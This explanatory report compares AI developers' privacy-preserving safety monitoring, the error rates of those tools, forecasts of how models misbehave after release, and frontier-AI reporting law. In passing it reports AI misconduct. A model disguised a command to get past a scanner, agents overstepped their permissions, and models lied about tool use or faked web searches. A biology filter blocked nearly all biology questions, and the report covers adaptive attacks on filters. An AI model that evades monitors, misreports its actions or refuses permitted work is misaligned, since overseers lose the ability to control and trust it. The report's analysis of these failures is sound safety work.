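OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, about two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described how the system looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's data-logging requirement, which was still in force.

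The two systems are now very similar:

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are kept | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's storage or, in a second version, OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview |
| What the customer learns | Category of harm, case status and transcript identifiers | The full alert |
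| What the developer learns | That there is an alert, plus metadata | The alert's category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer, which reports back | The customer, which can choose to share information |
| Status in November 2026 | Public beta for eligible customers | Documented option for approved customers |

OpenAI makes one exception to its privacy promise. It keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report such material.

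OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. By November, its developer documentation listed both versions of the system and referred to the white paper, so the system was past the preview stage. Customers still needed OpenAI's approval for zero data retention and had to set up their own storage for the version that preserves it.

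OpenAI's commitment to zero data retention is also less firm than the August announcement suggested. With written notice, the company can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. It can then store that customer's conversations, encrypted, on its own systems, with no human review unless the law requires it. It can also have staff read flagged conversations if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Some such power seems necessary, since a company that suspects a customer of planning an attack needs a way to find out more. But it means that customers of both developers depend on terms the developer can change.

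In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia also told CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that such systems are entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying them.

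Verification is hard because monitoring software has to decrypt conversations to analyse them. Customers must trust that the software does nothing else with the text and that nobody secretly changes it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, has proposed technical guarantees to replace some of this trust. One is remote attestation, which lets one computer prove to another which program it is running. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem for attestation because a proof covers only one version of the program.

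OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. Business Standard described this as an alpha test in November, so it is at a much earlier stage.

### What customers pay

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing data, reading and writing it, and managing keys. Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", and a rough calculation supports him. A billion tokens of English text take up about four gigabytes, so a company that processed a billion tokens a day would store about 120 gigabytes over 30 days. At an assumed price of ten cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost $12 a month. Records of long agent sessions could be many times larger, because each request may repeat the earlier conversation, but the cost would still be small for a large bank.

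Staff are likely to cost far more. Suppose a company runs a million harmless sessions a month and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. At 20 minutes per alert, checking them would take about 333 hours a month, or about two full-time analysts. Anthropic's September announcement gives no alert rate for customers to plan with. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI's preview did not explain how the system would handle false positives.

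Many large companies already have teams that watch for insider threats and have clearance to read the material. For these companies, keeping Anthropic's reviewers out may be worth the extra work. A small company with no security team may have nobody to deal with the alerts.

### Why developers release safety tools

The motive with the best evidence is the desire to win cautious customers. Anthropic changed an important safety policy after customers said it prevented them from using its models. One customer that Anthropic quotes said the safeguards would let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* listed zero data retention and price as the main benefits for customers, ahead of Fable 5.1's new abilities.

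Developers also use their internal practices as a selling point. Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Enterprise*, says that all the company's employees use the product in their work, and that the practices protecting its most sensitive research are the same ones it offers customers. This is relevant because a company has strong reasons to protect its own research. But a buyer would learn more from error rates than from knowing that Anthropic's staff use the product.

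Lower support and liability costs are also a plausible motive, though there is less direct evidence for it. When customers investigate their own alerts, the developer needs fewer reviewers, and conversations that it does not store cannot leak from its systems. OpenAI's terms also require customers who choose zero data retention to ensure that their users follow OpenAI's policies and to meet any legal duties to moderate and report content. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives cost savings as a reason for its design, and Anthropic took on months of engineering work to build EFS.

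Some developers also hope to influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that it hopes other developers will take inspiration from its goals. Tetali wants to work with others on standards for private safety monitoring. Tech Coalition reports that OpenAI hosted a child-safety hackathon in 2026 where 56 people from 16 companies worked on widening access to tools already in large-scale use.

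The retention dispute suggests that a single company has trouble setting a stricter standard. Anthropic's rule lasted 12 weeks before the company began exempting important customers, and in that time its main rival advertised a less intrusive alternative. The outcome may still be better than either starting point, because customers who had only single-request checks will now have monitoring across requests. But large companies had the most influence over the design, and a system that suits a bank with hundreds of security staff may not suit everyone else.

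### Selling a model together with its safeguards

A company that sells both a model and its safeguards has a conflict of interest. It profits when customers believe that the model is risky enough to need the safeguards but safe enough to buy with them. It also decides how sensitive the safeguards are, and false alarms may drive away more customers than missed attacks, which customers may never discover. Publishing a high miss rate for its own monitor would also give buyers a reason to choose another company's model.

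In cybersecurity, an AI developer can set the rules for using its model, grant exceptions to them and sell a product in the same market. Anthropic sells a vulnerability scanner called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that the company's Claude Opus 4.7 model blocks requests that look like high-risk hacking, and that organisations that need to do such work can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. A security company that uses the model may therefore need approval from a competitor. There is a good reason to vet people who want help with hacking, and nothing here suggests that Anthropic has treated a competitor unfairly.

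The main reply to the conflict-of-interest objection is that developers know their models best. They can test a safeguard on a model months before anyone else has access. They can read a model's internal activity, as OpenAI's newer monitors do, and they see attacks on many customers. Data from their own products can also greatly improve a safeguard, as it did for OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier.

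This is a strong argument for having developers build safeguards, but a much weaker one for letting developers alone judge how well they work. An outside tester can measure a monitor's miss rate without knowing how to build one, if the developer gives it access. Apollo Research did roughly this for auto mode, though Anthropic paid for the work and published the rates.

How much it helps to know the model also depends on the harm. OpenAI has used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to detect child sexual abuse material that people upload to its products. It has also used hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends Thorn's Safer to other developers, along with tools from Microsoft, Meta and YouTube. Eligible companies can get Microsoft's tool, PhotoDNA, through a free Tech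 Coalition programme. Recognising an illegal photograph depends on experience with such images and access to lists of known ones, and a developer's knowledge of its own language model helps little. That knowledge is much more useful for a permission check or a session monitor, which has to recognise how a particular model tends to go wrong.

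## Does a tool that works inside a company work for its customers?

A developer's knowledge of its own model remains useful after release, because customers use the same model. But customers make different requests than staff do and work on different systems, and a few want to cause harm. A safety tool that made few mistakes on staff work may make more on customers' work.

Two developers published evidence on this problem in the summer of 2026. OpenAI tested how well it could predict how a model would behave with the public, and Anthropic loosened a filter that had blocked almost every biology question.

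### Users, systems and languages

Employees of an AI developer know a lot about AI agents and the code they ask those agents to change. Customers' knowledge varies much more. Garner Health made Claude Code's auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. Some of those employees presumably know less about shared repositories than an Anthropic engineer does. They may also give vaguer instructions, which could make it harder for auto mode to determine whether they agreed to an action.

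Customers' systems also differ from the developer's, and the number of blocks alone does not show how well a tool works on them. At Gusto, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the tool is useful. But if auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in the staff tests, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁶). Most of the blocks at Gusto could therefore be mistakes, and someone would have to review them to find out.

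Language can make a bigger difference. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a filter can do well in English and badly in other languages because nobody has exercised its decision boundary in them. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten African languages, starting from questions that experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. AI models turned these questions into policies and conversations, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The table gives F1 scores for OpenAI's public classifiers and for one of the general models behind them.

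| | All in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |

A platform in Kenya or Nigeria would apparently get better results by keeping its policy in English and using the smaller model. Poor translation may explain some of the drop in the last column, because Google Translate handled the policies worse than the conversations. The researchers discarded the worst translations, but native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages.

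English is not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 61 configurations of chat models and found that, for 22 of them, harmful answers were easier to get in English than in languages with little training data. The study covers the models' own refusals, not separate filters, but it suggests that developers have to test each language rather than assume that protection weakens by a fixed amount outside English.

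### The same error rates with fewer harmful actions

Even if a tool's error rates stay the same after release, its blocks can become much more or less reliable. Take a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%, as in the staff tests of auto mode, and apply them to 100,000 actions:

| Harmful actions | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
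|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 8 | about 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

The last column is precision, *b*(1 − *n*) / [*b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*p*], where, as before, *b* is the base rate, *n* is the false negative rate and *p* is the false positive rate. Half of the blocks would be correct at a base rate of *p*/(*p* + 1 − *n*), which is about 0.48%, or one harmful action in every 209.

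A customer with 10 harmful actions would see about 48 mistaken blocks for every correct one, and might conclude that the tool was broken, even though the tool would catch the same share of harmful actions as in the other two rows. Whether the tool is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a mistaken block wastes a minute of someone's time, the tool saves time overall as long as the average harmful action would waste more than 48 minutes, and deleting a live database would waste far more.

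The false positive rate may not stay at 0.4%. If it doubled because a customer had not told auto mode which repositories to trust, the 100,000 actions would include about 800 mistaken blocks, and the share of blocks that were correct in the middle row would fall to 9%. If only the false negative rate changed, rising to 30%, that share would fall only to 15%, but 30 harmful actions would get through instead of 17.

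### Attackers who adapt

The 17% figure is for agents that overstepped while trying to be helpful. Most were not looking for ways around the filter, though OpenAI's long-running model disguised a command after a scanner blocked it.

A human attacker deliberately looks for gaps. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of harmful action, and a filter always catches eight of them and always misses the other two. Its false negative rate is 20%. Once an attacker discovers the two that work and uses only those, the same filter misses everything that attacker does.

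Tests with a fixed set of attacks tend to make a tool look more effective than it is. None of Trajectory Labs' prompt injections succeeded against auto mode, but they had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models tested. A determined attacker would develop attacks against the model the customer uses.

### Forecasting a model's behaviour from earlier conversations

OpenAI can estimate some customer risks before launch. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, published in June 2026, introduced Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. A developer needs this rate because it is the base rate for any tool that checks the model's answers. The method does not forecast how often a safety tool will miss the misbehaviour, which the developer also needs to know.

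Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before.
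4. Another model counts the known kinds, and their frequency becomes the forecast.
5. After launch, OpenAI counts them again in real conversations, using the same grading instructions.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models. In the main test, they used people's conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The table shows seven of the 20, as rates per 100,000 answers.

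| | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

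Across the models OpenAI studied, the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation did best where behaviour changed a lot, as with lying about tools, which became three times as common.

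One could instead assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight. This advantage matters because developers most need a warning about large changes, but it rests on few cases.

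OpenAI also compared the simulation with its usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three launches, there were 13 cases in which the rate of banned content changed by that much. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in seven.

OpenAI's June summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the team registered two sets. It registered the first on March 6, before the launch. It then improved the simulation and registered the second on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have fitted the second set to the results, so it is a fair test of the method. But anyone deciding in March whether to launch GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set, which did not significantly outperform either alternative.

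### Why the forecasts went wrong

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages then came from the right period, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked mattered less, which is encouraging for predicting customers' behaviour from earlier data.

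But the earlier data came from customers, and OpenAI left employees' conversations out of the ChatGPT study. In a separate experiment, it used about 120,000 employee coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave when employees used it. Another model imitated the responses of software tools, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could have done the damage OpenAI wanted to forecast. The imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, and its imitation was realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real session did little better than guessing.

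OpenAI used data from each group, customers and staff, to predict results only for that same group. It did not test whether staff sessions predict what customers will experience, which a developer needs to know when a tool has run only internally.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users were different people with older habits. According to Williams and colleagues, the average error rose modestly, from a factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI data to 2.44 with WildChat. But Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Employees of an AI company use agents heavily, so their data may have the opposite weakness and represent ordinary conversations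 poorly.

Deployment Simulation is also of little use for very rare events. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The replayed messages come from people who were talking to the old model, so they cannot include attacks that people invent for the new one. For something like help with a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic, a developer needs other tests and probably a stricter filter.

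### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic chose very strict safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. When a classifier flags a biology request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the launch safeguards also rerouted some requests about hacking, chemistry and copying the model's abilities.

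At launch, Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to CMOtech UK. That average includes many people who never ask about biology and might never have noticed the filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist could hardly have used the model for work.

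On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. People could then get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork much more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

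Anthropic knew when it launched Fable 5 that harmless requests would trigger the filter. It had deliberately blocked almost all biology, and warned at the time that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Anthropic asks users to keep sending feedback, but it does not name any failure that they discovered, so its account does not show that customers revealed a problem internal testing had missed.

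The 85% figure covers all fallbacks, including correct ones. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on harmless requests and 100 on dangerous ones, and the new one causes 150 on the same requests. Those 150 could include all 100 dangerous requests and 50 harmless ones, or only 70 dangerous requests and 80 harmless ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but it published no false negative rate. The announcement is good evidence that customers will meet fewer obstacles, but weak evidence that the filter protects as well as before.

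A developer can also reduce false positives by changing what it allows. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because the later model is now allowed to help people find software vulnerabilities, though not exploit them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a change of policy, so a customer comparing the two versions cannot tell how much more accurate the classifier has become.

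### Which tests support a claim about customers?

Tests on staff logs can show whether a tool would annoy people who work much like the developer's staff. Developers need evidence from outside that group to claim that the tool protects customers.

Testing a tool on attacks that its developer has never seen, as Apollo did in its retest of auto mode, is a good start. But once the developer studies the tool's failures on those attacks, they are no longer unseen, and someone has to write new ones.

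Outside testers can also try situations that the developer did not think of. In Ji and colleagues' clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorised changes, largely because it does not review edits inside the project folder. The test could not show how often customers would run into this gap.

A staged release tests a tool in customers' real systems while limiting the damage if something goes wrong. It is better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 10,000 independent preview sessions produced no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (the upper 95% limit), or about 300 per million. Early customers may also be more skilled or more willing to take risks than those who get the tool by default.

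Customers can run their own trials before anyone else uses an agent. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations, running 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. However, they use imitations of any tools that could make changes, so side effects and delays remain untested until the agent goes live. Nubank therefore follows the simulations with live evaluation.

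Only measurement after release can show how often a tool fails in customers' actual work, and it has to include actions that the tool allowed. In the example with 100 harmful actions, the 17 misses are scattered among about 99,500 allowed actions. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random would have an 84% chance of finding none of the misses. Checking a larger share of the suspicious actions, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, is more efficient. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for rare failures in their simulation.

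A single measurement is also not enough, because in OpenAI's data the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI excluded business customers' conversations from the study, so its forecasts and later checks provide little evidence of how the models behave for those customers.

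## What does the law require developers to report about internal use?

Developers decide for themselves whether to run tests like these and whether to publish the results. But California and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to explain how they manage the most severe risks, including some from their own use of those models, and to report serious incidents. New York will do so from January 1, 2027, and Illinois mostly from 2028. None of the four requires developers to publish the error rates of their safety tools.

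| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that earn over $500 million a year | The same, if the model has a connection to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
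| What triggers a report | The end of each reporting period, or an incident | The same | Placing a model on the market, a material change in its risk, or an incident |
| What the regulator receives | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, and incident reports | The same, plus a registration statement | A safety framework, Model Reports and incident reports |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
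| Regular deadline | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Tied to events, not a fixed quarterly date |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What stays confidential | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | The same | The full framework and Model Reports |
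| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

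The law covers only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. An agent that deletes part of a shared code repository falls far short of this threshold, so the law doesn't cover most of what a permission check stops in daily work.

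A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. Three of the ten required subjects directly concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law sets no standard that the safeguards must meet.

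Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new model, but only when they deploy it. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. If a developer gives a model to its staff in January and to customers in July, the state should receive a summary of any internal-use risk assessment in the spring, but the developer doesn't have to publish the transparency report until July. If it never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish one.

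### What California keeps confidential

Developers submit the internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The state does not have to approve the schedule, and the law does not define "reasonable".

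The duty's wording also gives the developer some control over what it reports. The developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the framework it has written for itself largely determines how often it assesses that risk and for which models.

Legislators originally planned more openness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, confirms that they removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. They made this and other changes to answer the bill's opponents. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

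The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials who need the information may see them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents, but that report does not cover the summaries.

SB 53 lets officials share incident reports and employees' complaints with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the law sets out no procedure for the attorney general to find out that a summary was misleading.

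### Which incidents developers must report

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

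Only the last requires no actual harm, and it is probably the most likely to arise in staff use. Whether it applies depends heavily on the developer's judgement. If a model disguises a command to get past a security scanner, it has arguably used deception, but the developer also has to decide whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Theft is a larger omission. If someone copied the weights of an unreleased model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to injury or catastrophe. METR had named stolen weights as one of the main dangers of internal use. According to the committee's analysis, some incident categories were narrowed to cases that "actually result in harm" as a concession to opponents.

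A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have the same duty to report, but the section on penalties names only large developers.

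Penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and failures to follow the developer's own framework. They can reach $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so a company that values its reputation may worry more about being sued than about the fine.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and give them monthly updates. These rules probably don't cover an engineer who only uses an internal model and notices it disabling a monitor, although California's general whistleblower law may still help.

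### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She signed the current text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on March 27, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The original would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers. The amended law dropped all three and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

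The remaining provisions of New York's law closely follow SB 53, including the thresholds, the subjects of the framework and the four kinds of incident. But New York's regulator has more control over the reporting. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The regulator can pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

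New York's reporting period for incidents also starts earlier. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has, so they cannot always wait for an investigation to end. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the regulator's website, a 24-hour warning to the police does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

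Large developers must register with the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which opened its portal on November 10. They must identify their major owners, name three contacts for official inquiries, and help pay for the office. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a developer that fails to file or pay can face penalties of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is a small sum for such a company.

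DIGIT currently wants developers to submit each internal-use summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a developer assessed a model and gave it to staff on January 2, the summary might not reach the state until April 30, almost four months later. By then, the staff could have moved on to the model's successor.

### Audits in Illinois

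Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also requires developers to submit confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

The main addition is a yearly audit, in which an independent auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to send the audit report to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

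Most of these duties begin on January 1, 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists two exceptions that begin a year earlier: the requirement for statements identifying a developer and its owners, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

### When does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The answer is more complicated in Europe because the AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built from them. A coding agent, for example, is a system that combines a model with tools and permissions.

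The Act applies to a system when a provider places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper read this as covering a developer that deploys a system internally in the EU. A developer whose staff use a system only in California may therefore be outside this rule until it brings the system to the EU.

The Act's rules on models mention only placing a model on the market, not using it internally. Recital 97 partly addresses this by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but create no duties by themselves. Staff normally use a model through a system with tools and access to company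 infrastructure, so most internal use of a leading model in Europe would probably count as placing it on the market.

The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would fit the first exemption. Kwon and Casper argue that an agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model would not fit it, because that research is meant to produce a product.

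It is reasonable to describe an unreleased model as in development, but the agent writing its training code is already in service. A developer might argue that the agent's work is also exempt, because all work on an unreleased model is development. Distinguishing the agent from the new model is sensible in principle, but no court has tested the distinction, and it may be hard to apply when the two share most of their weights.

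The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework, which describes their processes in general terms, and a Model Report, which contains detailed evaluation results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. They also report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. Signatories therefore report some thefts that California's definition leaves out.

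The Model Report would give a regulator the most information about internal use, but signatories owe it only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal-only systems the authorities will mainly receive the general framework. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, a Model Report should be due for that model too. Developers have an interest in the narrower interpretation, and the Commission could help by settling the question.

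The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal from the market would achieve little if only staff use the model, but an order to reduce the risk could matter. At the $500 million revenue threshold in the American laws, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum, and the gap grows with revenue.

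### How OpenAI turns the duties into procedures

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. It covers four kinds of risk: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For most of these, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by capability. Models in the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read their reasoning.

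Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a new tier. It then considers the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If so, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. One subsidiary is responsible for complying with California's law, and another, in Ireland, is responsible for complying with the EU Code.

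OpenAI's procedure for incidents has four steps:

1. Someone notices a possible incident. The warning can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press.
2. Staff decide whether it is a safety incident and how severe it is, using definitions broader than those in the law.
3. A response team contains the problem and investigates its cause and effects.
4. OpenAI analyses whether any law requires a report, and if so sends one within the deadline.

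The broad definitions in the second step help because staff don't have to interpret a statute before raising an alarm. The timing of the fourth step may need attention. OpenAI describes using information from the investigation and repair in its reports, which is easy to do within 15 days but much harder within 72 hours. The framework lists California and EU laws among those it is meant to satisfy, but not New York's.

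OpenAI's framework applies to models that the company has released to others. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of circumvented oversight. The word "including" implies other risks to manage, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help make a weapon. OpenAI's framework does describe screening staff and restricting access to unreleased models, but its procedure for assessing risk appears narrower than the statute's wording.

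OpenAI's November 2026 policy goes much further, requiring a safety review before any model moves from research to staff use. OpenAI also says its older Preparedness Framework can exceed legal requirements. But SB 53 penalises developers for failing to follow their own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document. If OpenAI skipped a review that only the November policy required, California might have no case unless the company had also made a misleading statement about its practices.

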